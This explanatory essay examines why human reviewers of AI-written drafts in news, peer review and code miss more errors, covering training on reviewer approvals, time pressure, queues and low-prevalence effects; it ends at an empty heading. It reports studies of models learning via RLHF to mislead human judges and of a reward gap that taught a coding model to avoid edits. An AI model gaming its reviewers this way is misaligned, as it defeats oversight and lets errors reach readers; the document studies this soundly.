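# Why human reviewers catch fewer errors when an AI system adapts to their review

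## What a hybrid editorial workflow is and what it means for an AI to adapt to it

In a hybrid editorial workflow, an AI system writes a draft and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it takes effect. The draft may be a news story, a scientific paper or a change to a computer program, and it takes effect when it is published, accepted or merged into the shared code. The reviewer may be an editor, a referee or a programmer, and can correct the draft as well as approve or reject it. Journalism researchers also use the word "hybrid" more broadly. Stenbom Swedling's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* applies "hybridisation" to the whole entanglement of people and machines in news work, but the narrower sense is the one that matters for catching errors.

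Organisations put a human reviewer in the workflow to keep control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many outputs and then retrains or redesigns the system. In the paper's medical example, a radiologist does the first and a system designer does the second. Some AI products now combine the two, so a reviewer's decision on a draft also helps train later versions of the model, though the reviewer may not think of it as training. An error that the reviewer overlooks then enters the training data as an example of good output.

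### From draft to verdict and back

In a hybrid editorial workflow, an AI produces a draft, a reviewer gives a verdict, and an approved draft takes effect. Many workflows stop there, but in others a person or program also uses the verdict to shape later drafts.

*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a desk at Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer* that handles the first three steps. Reporters give their notes to an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. The specialist and the reporter both check the result, especially the quotations, because the AI gets those wrong most often. An editor there told the magazine that errors come up but none has reached publication, though the newsroom can only count errors that somebody noticed. Any fourth step at such a desk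 would be informal, with the specialist learning which instructions produce copy that reporters approve.

A researcher writes a manuscript with an AI's help and submits it to a scientific journal. An editor either rejects it immediately (a desk rejection) or sends it to referees, whose written reports lead to acceptance, rejection or an invitation to revise. The researcher can paste those reports into the AI and ask for a new version.

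Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has automated the whole process of updating its coding model, Composer, from programmers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this works. Composer edits a program, and the programmer keeps the edit, discards it or complains. Cursor converts these reactions into reward signals, which are numbers the model is trained to increase. It then adjusts the model, runs automatic tests for regressions and ships the new version, as often as every five hours.

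### What a desk can count

A hypothetical news desk receives 1,000 AI drafts a day, of which 100 contain a serious error. Eighty of these errors are visible, such as a date that contradicts the paragraph above it. The other 20 are buried, such as a plausible source that the AI made up. Reviewers catch 90% of the visible errors and 30% of the buried ones.

| Kind of error | Drafts | Caught | Escaped |
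|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Buried | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers approve, here 22%. An escaped error is one that passes review and takes effect, and the desk has 22 a day. Buried errors make up a fifth of all errors but almost two thirds of those that escape. The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that reviewers reject or send back, so at a rate of 5% they would reject or send back 45 of the 900 sound drafts. Throughput is the number of drafts reviewers review in a given time.

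An error in every tenth draft is plausible. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked an editor at the regional daily *Bergens Tidende* how many AI summaries need a fix, and the editor guessed about one in ten. But most of those fixes are for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and the editor "almost never" sees invented facts, so the imaginary desk has a much harder job. A colleague at the newspaper's parent company called invented facts "surprisingly common" in AI content generally. Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund his research centre.

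A low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound drafts sent back, because a desk that sends back every draft has a miss rate of zero but is useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the checking of AI outputs with signal detection theory, which describes judgments from noisy evidence by two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong drafts from sound ones, and response bias is how readily the person objects, given the same evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls the miss rate the false positive rate, because it counts an approval as a "positive".

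Nobody can compute either rate without ground truth, meaning a verdict on the draft that is independent of the reviewer. For a program, a full set of tests can supply it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where a machine can check the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where verification takes a qualified practitioner. News is closer to law, since somebody has to call the source. A real news desk would therefore know about the 78 errors it caught but not the 22 it missed, except the few that readers report.

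### Three routes of adaptation

An AI adapts to review when reviewers' approvals of earlier drafts change what it produces later. This can happen in three main ways.

One is training on human verdicts, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, typically by picking the better of two. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each output a score *r*, and in the usual version developers fit the scores so that

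$$P(\text{a person prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Equal scores mean that people should prefer each output half the time, and a two-point lead means that they should prefer *a* about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher, normally with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person short of time rates it as correct, and what the reward model predicts. Training acts directly on the last, so it improves correctness only where the three agree. If raters regularly miss some kind of error, a reward model that imitates them will miss it too.

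Some systems are trained without a reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Cursor Tab this way. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and its training uses records of which suggestions users accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar system in which pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance, while ten seconds without a press, or any other edit, counts as rejection. A suggestion can therefore be recorded as rejected when the programmer was only distracted.

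Training on ground truth falls outside the definition because a reviewer's approval doesn't cause the model to change. Developers of coding agents, for example, also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This changes the model a great deal, but the reward comes from an automatic check such as a test.

The second route is selection, which doesn't change the model. A program might generate ten drafts of every story and forward the one that most resembles drafts that have passed before. A person can also do the choosing. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes a double-blind test of whether its system, The AI Scientist, could get a paper through peer review at a conference workshop, whose organisers had agreed to the test. According to The Decoder, people chose the topic and picked the most promising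 papers to submit. One of the three submissions passed review, with scores that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put above the workshop's average threshold for human papers, and the team withdrew it as planned. We can't tell how much the selection helped, because the reviewers never saw the papers that weren't chosen. The people choosing also relied on their general sense of what referees like, which tied their choices less closely to earlier verdicts than a trained filter would.

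A system can filter its output before review without adapting to the reviewer. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one model proposes headlines and search terms for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the proposals before a journalist sees them. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six proposals across the newsrooms that use the system. A filter that compares a headline with its article tests something close to correctness, but if it were tuned to predict which headlines journalists will accept, it would select for their approval instead.

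The third route depends on a person who uses the AI. When reviewers object to parts of a paper, its author has the AI rewrite those parts and submits the paper again, to the same journal or another one. The AI doesn't need to remember the first attempt because the author does. This route is more open at some institutions than at others. The Organization Science AI Task Force, in *More Versus Better, Part III*, reports that this management journal desk-rejects the overwhelming majority of AI-written papers and rarely invites a resubmission. Most authors of such papers therefore don't get a second round there, but they can still send another journal a manuscript that is better defended against objections.

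### What adaptation is not

*The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried using AI to write 150-word story summaries. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, recounts that an error got through despite the site's guardrails. An escaped error alone is not evidence of adaptation, because a model can be wrong without having adapted to its reviewers. At the invented desk, 22 errors escape each day even though the AI has never received a verdict on anything.

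A model that has simply improved is harder to distinguish from one that has adapted to its reviewers, because the miss rate can rise in both cases. Suppose the desk switches to a new model, developed without the reviewers' verdicts, and errors of both kinds fall by half, to 40 visible and 10 buried. At the old catch rates, reviewers find 39 of the 50 and miss 11, so the miss rate stays at 22%. If only the visible errors fall by half, leaving 40 visible and 20 buried, reviewers find 42 of the 60 and miss 18. The desk then publishes fewer errors than before, but the miss rate rises to 30%, even though the model has not adapted to the reviewers. A rising miss rate therefore cannot establish by itself that a model has adapted or that readers are worse off. Identifying the cause requires a comparison, for instance between two copies of a model, one trained on reviewers' verdicts and the other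 on ground truth.

A tired reviewer misses more errors even when the drafts haven't changed. An editor could check for fatigue by mixing some of last month's drafts into today's pile, since a tired reviewer will do worse on those too. The editor could also measure effort. When Wen and colleagues had people judge programs that a model wrote before and after training, the judges spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes, so reduced effort is an unlikely explanation.

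This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, whether or not the model represents a reviewer. For example, part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. Over successive versions, the model came to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell until Cursor's staff noticed the trend and changed the reward. A blind spot, meaning a kind of error that most reviewers miss in the time they have, can reward the wrong behaviour in much the same way as that gap in the scoring formula.

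Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about this. They argue that real users trying to get work done are hard to fool, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. That seems right for failures that users notice. But one of their measures of success is how often an edit stays in the codebase, which rose by 2.28% in a test of Composer 1.5. This measure also counts edits with bugs that users didn't notice.

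### A hard case: learning house style

Adaptation does not always do harm, as when a model learns house style from its editors. In June 2025 the BBC began a public trial of a tool that rewrites stories from partner organisations in BBC style, with a senior journalist reviewing each one, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). Rewriting a story by hand takes about half an hour, according to *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026).

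A broadcaster could train such a tool on its journalists' corrections in any of the three ways that *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes. Training can use the edited text as a model answer to imitate, use a preference pair that ranks the edited version above the original, or minimise the amount of editing. Editors supply this data in the course of their own work, whereas RLHF developers usually have to pay their raters.

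This fits the definition of adaptation, and it is also what the broadcaster wants. Adaptation does harm only where the reviewer's verdict differs from the ground truth. On points of style the two are the same, because house style is whatever the broadcaster's editors say it is.

Edits are not labelled as changes of style or fact, though. In the scheme of Misra and colleagues, a draft that the user leaves untouched has a cost of zero, so a flawless story and a story with an unnoticed invented source count the same. Their mathematical guarantees assume that a user always has at least some chance of turning a draft into the best possible one, which is reasonable for a clumsy sentence but doubtful for an error that the editor has no way to see. The cost also doesn't reflect how serious a corrected error was, because their experiments measure it as an edit distance, roughly the number of word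 fragments that the user inserts, deletes or replaces. Correcting a death toll from 14 to 41 therefore adds almost nothing to the cost, far less than rewriting a weak opening paragraph.

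## How the time spent on each draft determines the errors caught

Reviewers can miss a growing share of errors even when the AI learns nothing from their verdicts. It is enough for the AI to produce more drafts while the reviewers' hours stay the same. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on reviewing as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where *V* is the number of drafts that need review in a period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs for each one at the depth the institution requires, and *C* is the reviewing time available. A reviewer who has a 480-minute day and needs ten minutes a draft can handle 48 drafts.

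Reading is only part of *L*. A reviewer must also decide whether a passage states a fact, an inference, or an opinion, judge it by the standard for that kind of statement, and act on the judgment, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Naito expects a more accurate model to shorten only the judging, mostly because reviewers check less when errors are rare.

When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers either leave some drafts unread or read all of them less thoroughly. Both lower *d*, the probability that they detect an error. If a share *p* of drafts is wrong, *Vp*(1 − *d*) errors escape. To outsiders the institution seems to work as before, because reviewers keep approving drafts and reporting their throughput. (Hiring, Naito argues, only postpones the overload if submissions grow at a compound rate.)

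Naito calls the inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis" and has no measurements of *L* or *C* for any institution. The inequality is still close to arithmetic, but it doesn't specify how fast detection falls as the time per draft shrinks.

### The chance of finding an error in *t* minutes

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, takes a formula for this from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

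$$1 - e^{-t/\kappa}$$

where κ is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula rests on the assumption that a reviewer who has found nothing so far is as likely to find the error in the next minute as in any earlier one. The share of errors still unfound then shrinks by the same proportion every minute. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the remainder in the next five.

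Suppose one reviewer has a 480-minute day, divides it equally among the drafts, and receives an error in every tenth draft.

| Drafts a day | Minutes per draft | Errors present | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 4.8 | 86% | 4.15 | 0.65 |
| 96 | 5 | 9.6 | 63% | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 192 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 39% | 7.6 | 11.6 |

When volume quadruples, about 18 times as many errors escape review, because there are four times as many errors to catch and the miss rate rises about four and a half times, from 14% to 61%.

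The number of errors caught also rises, from about four a day to nearly eight. When the time per draft is very short, the chance of finding an error is roughly *t*/κ, so the number caught per day approaches a limit of 9.6 however many drafts arrive. Near that limit, almost every additional error escapes. A desk that counts only the errors it catches would miss this and conclude that review was improving.

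A better model could make up for the lost review time, but to keep missed errors at 0.65 a day with 192 drafts, its error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.56%.

Under the formula, a reviewer also catches more errors by skimming every draft than by reading some in full and skipping the rest. A reviewer who gave 48 of 192 drafts the full ten minutes and approved the other 144 unread would catch 4.15 errors. Giving every draft two and a half minutes would catch 7.6, because the first minutes on any draft catch the most errors.

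### How long it pays to look

So far, the volume of drafts has determined the time spent on each one. Lijo considers a reviewer who can choose this time and wants to waste as few minutes as possible, including other people's. An error takes *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and takes other people *c* minutes later if it escapes.

If a share *q* of drafts is wrong, the chance that a draft still holds an unfound error after *t* minutes of checking is *q*e^(−*t*/κ). One more minute finds that error with probability of about 1/κ and saves *c* − *R* minutes if it does. Checking therefore pays until the expected saving has dropped to one minute, which happens when

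$$q\,e^{-t/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

The left side is the share of drafts that go out wrong, and the right side does not contain *q*. A well-calibrated reviewer, meaning one who knows the true error rate, therefore lets errors through at the same rate however good the model is. In Lijo's words, a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". If κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and each escaped error does ten hours of damage, that rate is 0.85% of drafts. The reviewer should then spend 12.3 minutes checking each draft if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and about 50 seconds if it is wrong 1% of the time.

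This holds until the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. Checking is then no longer worth the effort, so the reviewer should stop, and any further drop in the model's error rate lowers the rate the reader sees by the same amount. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the model's rate is below 0.85%.

As the model errs less often, the miss rate climbs steeply while the escape rate stays constant. The reviewer misses 8.5% of wrong drafts when the model errs 10% of the time, and 85% when it errs 1% of the time. Readers still see as many errors in the same number of drafts, and the reviewer has acted reasonably. This is another way the miss rate can rise without the model adapting to the review.

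It is a different matter if the reviewer is wrong about the model. Suppose the model errs 10% of the time and the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer then spends 50 seconds on each draft instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong, ten times as many as should. A clock at the reviewer's desk would show about 12 minutes saved per draft. Once somebody has dealt with the extra errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, overrating a model's reliability by a factor *m* costs

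$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

minutes per draft, provided the reviewer still checks at all. Underrating it tenfold costs only about seven minutes, so distrust is the cheaper mistake. The exact costs depend on the exponential formula, but the direction does not. Lijo proves that under any detection curve, a reviewer who expects fewer errors never checks more and never lets fewer through.

### A test on AI reviewers

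Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers and collected no data on people. In 540 sessions, Claude models drafted or checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures on three companies. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic. In the main tests, a draft had either no error or one that Lijo had planted, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. With those values, checking every line saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

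When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Extra lookups had diminishing returns, as the exponential formula predicts, but the fit is loose. The best exponential curve gives roughly 28%, 62% and 95%, and with only 25 faulty drafts at each setting, the data are only weak evidence for it over a straight line.

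When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it checked more as that rate rose. In 96% of sessions it checked either nothing or all nine lines, switching near the 4.5% error rate at which its instructions made checking worthwhile. These sessions did not test the constant escape rate, because nine lookups cover every line and a complete check caught every error.

The result on over-trust was much clearer. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 sessions, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. All of those errors got through because the reviewer had not looked at a line that would have exposed them, and it made the correction whenever it did look at such a line. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly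 helped. In 26 of 40 sessions, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

An AI that is told how many minutes checking takes and how many a missed error loses can calculate how much checking is worthwhile, and the AI in this test often wrote out that calculation. People rarely know the error rate or how much a missed error will set them back. The test shows that false confidence can do harm entirely by reducing the reviewer's effort, but it doesn't show how much harm it does when the reviewer is human.

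### Where the law fails

Lijo's constant escape rate depends on the simplifying assumptions that each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and reviewers never raise false alarms. It also assumes that reviewers decide in advance how long to check a draft and keep checking after they find an error. If they stop at the first error instead, the escape rate rises from 0.60% of drafts when 30% are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more errors get through when the model is better.

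The exponential curve is a bigger worry. Lijo also tried Weibull curves, in which the chance of finding an error in the next minute rises or falls as the search goes on, and the escape rate was no longer constant. The eighteenfold rise in the table depends on the choice of curve just as much. If reviewers still catch 63% of errors in five minutes but have to read their way into a draft before they notice much (a Weibull curve with shape 2), going from 48 drafts to 192 multiplies the escapes by about 170. If they spot some errors at once and then slow down (shape 0.5), the factor is about 8. Skimming also loses its advantage in the slow-start case, where reading 48 drafts properly catches 4.7 errors and skimming all 192 catches 4.2. Escapes rise faster than volume on all three curves, but the factor of 18 isn't reliable without measurements of reviewers on the drafts they actually read.

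Some errors also take longer to find than others. The imaginary news desk caught 90% of its visible errors and 30% of its buried ones. If each kind follows the exponential law, a buried error takes about six and a half times as long to find. Halving the reading time would raise the number of missed errors from 22 a day to 42, and most of the additional ones would be visible. Doubling the reading time would cut the number to about 11, nearly all buried.

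Some errors can't be found by reading alone. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the same exponential law but adds a floor, a probability of error that remains however long the review lasts. An invented source might be one of these errors if the reviewer has only the text and can't call anyone to check it. These errors are published in proportion to how often the model makes them, so fewer are published when the model makes fewer, contrary to Lijo's result.

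### What happened when patent examiners got less time

The best evidence on human reviewers predates generative AI. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the US Patent Office, which sets the hours an examiner should spend on an application and reduces them by 10 to 15% with each promotion. An examiner of compound tools gets 19.7 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 10.2 hours at GS-14. Over the same grades, the allowance for artificial intelligence applications falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

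The study followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's work across grades, so the differences between grades can't be due to lenient examiners being promoted more often. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not get easier ones.

As examiners' hours per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure accounts for years of experience. Examiners also appear to have searched less, since a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents came from them rather than from applicants. Fewer of their rejections were for obviousness, which takes the most time to establish because an examiner has to combine evidence from several earlier documents.

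The higher grant rate could mean only that hurried examiners were less fussy. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman studied about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners, which suggests that the additional grants were weaker. They estimate that giving every examiner GS-7 hours would reduce the number of American patents granted by 40,000 to 45,000 a year.

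Promotion can also loosen supervision, since supervisors formally check less of an examiner's work after the last two promotions and may informally relax before that. But the grant rate jumped at earlier promotions as well, and then tended to fall the longer an examiner stayed in the same grade. An examiner learning to work within a new time limit could produce that pattern, but growing laxity would not. The foreign verdicts are only a rough guide to which applications deserved refusal, and the study cannot give a miss rate because nobody knows how many of all the applications did. The study is still strong evidence that less time leads reviewers to approve more work, and worse work.

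The link between time and detection is weaker in radiology. *Computed tomographic colonography: how many and how fast should radiologists report?* compared radiologists reading scans of the bowel. Those who spent longer on the scans they called normal found more polyps, but a 16% increase in time went with only a 1% increase in detection. These radiologists averaged about half an hour on a normal scan. The exponential law would predict a small gain after that long, but so would a theory in which time hardly matters. The slower radiologists may also have differed from the faster ones in other ways.

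### Why a queue pushes reviewers towards approval

Frakes and Wasserman explain why hurried patent examiners lean towards granting applications. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot set out a reason for refusal has to allow it. Allowing it takes almost no justification, while a vague rejection invites a reply that the examiner must deal with later.

Editors and programmers are under no such legal presumption, but they also often find it less work to approve a draft than to object to it. To object, they have to find the fault, explain it and read the draft again when it returns. The bias should run toward rejection where rejecting is quicker, as it is for a journal editor who can desk-reject a paper. A long queue would then be more likely to raise the false alarm rate.

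Bartolucci and Vivo show that a queue can have this effect on a perfectly rational reviewer. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. In the standard queueing formula they use, average waiting time is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so the same minute of checking adds far more waiting time on a busy day.

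Their reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it only if that probability exceeds

$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

Here θ is the cost of a minute of reviewing time, which rises with congestion, *K* is the loss from an escaped error, and κ is the rate of finding errors, the inverse of Lijo's mean time. Riskier drafts get just enough checking to bring the remaining risk down to π\*. This is Lijo's constant escape rate, except that it now rises whenever the queue gets longer. Lijo's ideal reviewer would need 592 minutes to give 48 drafts 12.3 minutes each, but the working day has only 480.

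In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common and leave everything else unchanged. The extra checking and rework lengthen the queue, and the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer would previously have checked a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, but now passes it unread. The parameters are invented, so the size of the increase means little, but the mechanism can operate without laziness or the psychological causes of missed errors.

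In code review, too, reviewers under time pressure inspected changes hastily and missed more defects, according to earlier research cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) felt pressed to review faster than before and worried more that their reviews were shallow. One said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests, the proposed changes that reviewers must approve). *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience while waiting times grew. Habit may explain that rise just as well as the queue does.

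Some errors that escape hasty review come back to the same team as repairs, so approving drafts quickly may not shorten the queue. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, or half an hour of review if an AI drafts it, but 15% of the AI's drafts fail after approval and need an average of 2.3 hours' more work. Even with these repairs, the AI-assisted task takes less time on average, at 51 minutes. But tasks wait longer for attention than they would if people did everything by hand, unless doing so would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

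## Why reviewers miss more when errors are rare and drafts read well

Reviewers with plenty of time still approve some wrong drafts. They approve more when errors are rare, when they trust the machine that wrote the draft, or when the draft reads well.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of the things one is looking for when they are rare. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* (Romero, 2026) quotes a definition that also includes ignoring contrary information from other sources, even when it is correct. Fluency is how easily a text reads, and people can mistake it for a sign that the content is right.

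| Effect | What the reviewer does differently | How an experiment can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence | Stops looking sooner, or wants more evidence before objecting | Change how often errors occur and keep the errors the same |
| Automation bias | Checks less because a machine produced the draft | Change the label and keep the draft the same |
| Fluency | Checks less because the draft reads well | Change the polish and keep the facts the same |

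AI drafts can set off all of these at once, because they come from a machine, usually read well and are mostly right.

### Rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured the low-prevalence effect in 2005, using images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. They suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up their search sooner and sooner. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

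Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them could not change an answer. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. As tools became rarer, their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%.

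These results give the two quantities of signal detection theory, sensitivity (*d′*) and response bias (*c*). If *H* is the share of targets that people report, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A higher *c* means that people want more evidence before they report a target. The average rates in this experiment give a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while *c* rises from 0.59 to 0.98 to 1.37. People could tell tools from toys about as well when tools were rare, but they were more reluctant to report one.

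Some of that reluctance is sensible. For a searcher who wants to minimize total mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally, the best value of *c* is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*, where *p* is the share of displays with a target. That value rises by about 1.04 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, while the searchers' threshold rose by only 0.78. But the two mistakes are seldom equally bad, because a missed weapon, or an invented source in print, does far more damage than a needless second look.

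Fleck and Mitroff let the other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but pressed the usual key out of habit. Such slips are easy to make when each answer takes less than three seconds. An editor who spends minutes on a draft and can reopen it before publication should make few of them.

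Slips can't explain the cancers missed in breast screening, where experts work more slowly. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where cancer was common, and missed a much smaller share of the same 50 cancers than the hospital's readers had. The session also differed from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

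Giving reviewers more time may not reduce these misses. When Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast, they still missed many targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists enforced slowness among several remedies that failed. The one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering. A reviewer whose mind wanders can have a draft open for ten minutes but spend only some of that time checking it, so the detection law in the previous section would overstate how much the reviewer catches.

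The rarity of each kind of error matters as well as the overall error rate. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. When the target was one of 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they spotted it only 27% of the time. Some of those items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, an editor who sees wrong dates every day and an invented court ruling once a year faces a similar problem with the ruling, even if the desk's overall error rate is high.

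There is less evidence on text. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, asked people to pick out fraudulent emails when 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the messages were fraudulent. Miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups, although earlier studies of phishing had found a low-prevalence effect. The 1% group had so few fraudulent emails that a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no effect for medical images either, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. It is reasonable to expect some low-prevalence effect when people review written drafts, but not to assume that it is the same size as in baggage screening.

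### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that invites a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, though 10p seems right at first.

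In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time.

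That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The change from that baseline is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when the chatbot was right and fell to 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

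Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Rarity can't explain this result, because errors were frequent enough to give people as much reason to stay alert as in the easiest of the visual searches.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles correctly, but there was no reliable sign that the time limit made them worse at telling good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right.

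| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong AI answer after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Adopted a right AI answer after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct on a puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the available AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, without making them more suspicious of good advice. But people still adopted most of the wrong answers they asked for. They also became better at the puzzles in general, and the drop from their unaided accuracy was no smaller than it was without rewards (about 19 points, compared with 12).

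Shaw and Nave tested payment for accuracy and immediate feedback only together, so either one could account for most of the effect. An employer can pay reviewers for accuracy if it can measure their accuracy. Immediate feedback is harder to supply because it requires ground truth for every draft, and an employer that had this would have little need for reviewers.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but still judge the result, and consider it broader than automation bias. A record of someone adopting a wrong answer doesn't show which of these terms applies. The experiments also didn't include a human adviser who gave the same wrong answers, so they can't show how much people deferred because the adviser was a machine.

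### The same wrong grade under two labels

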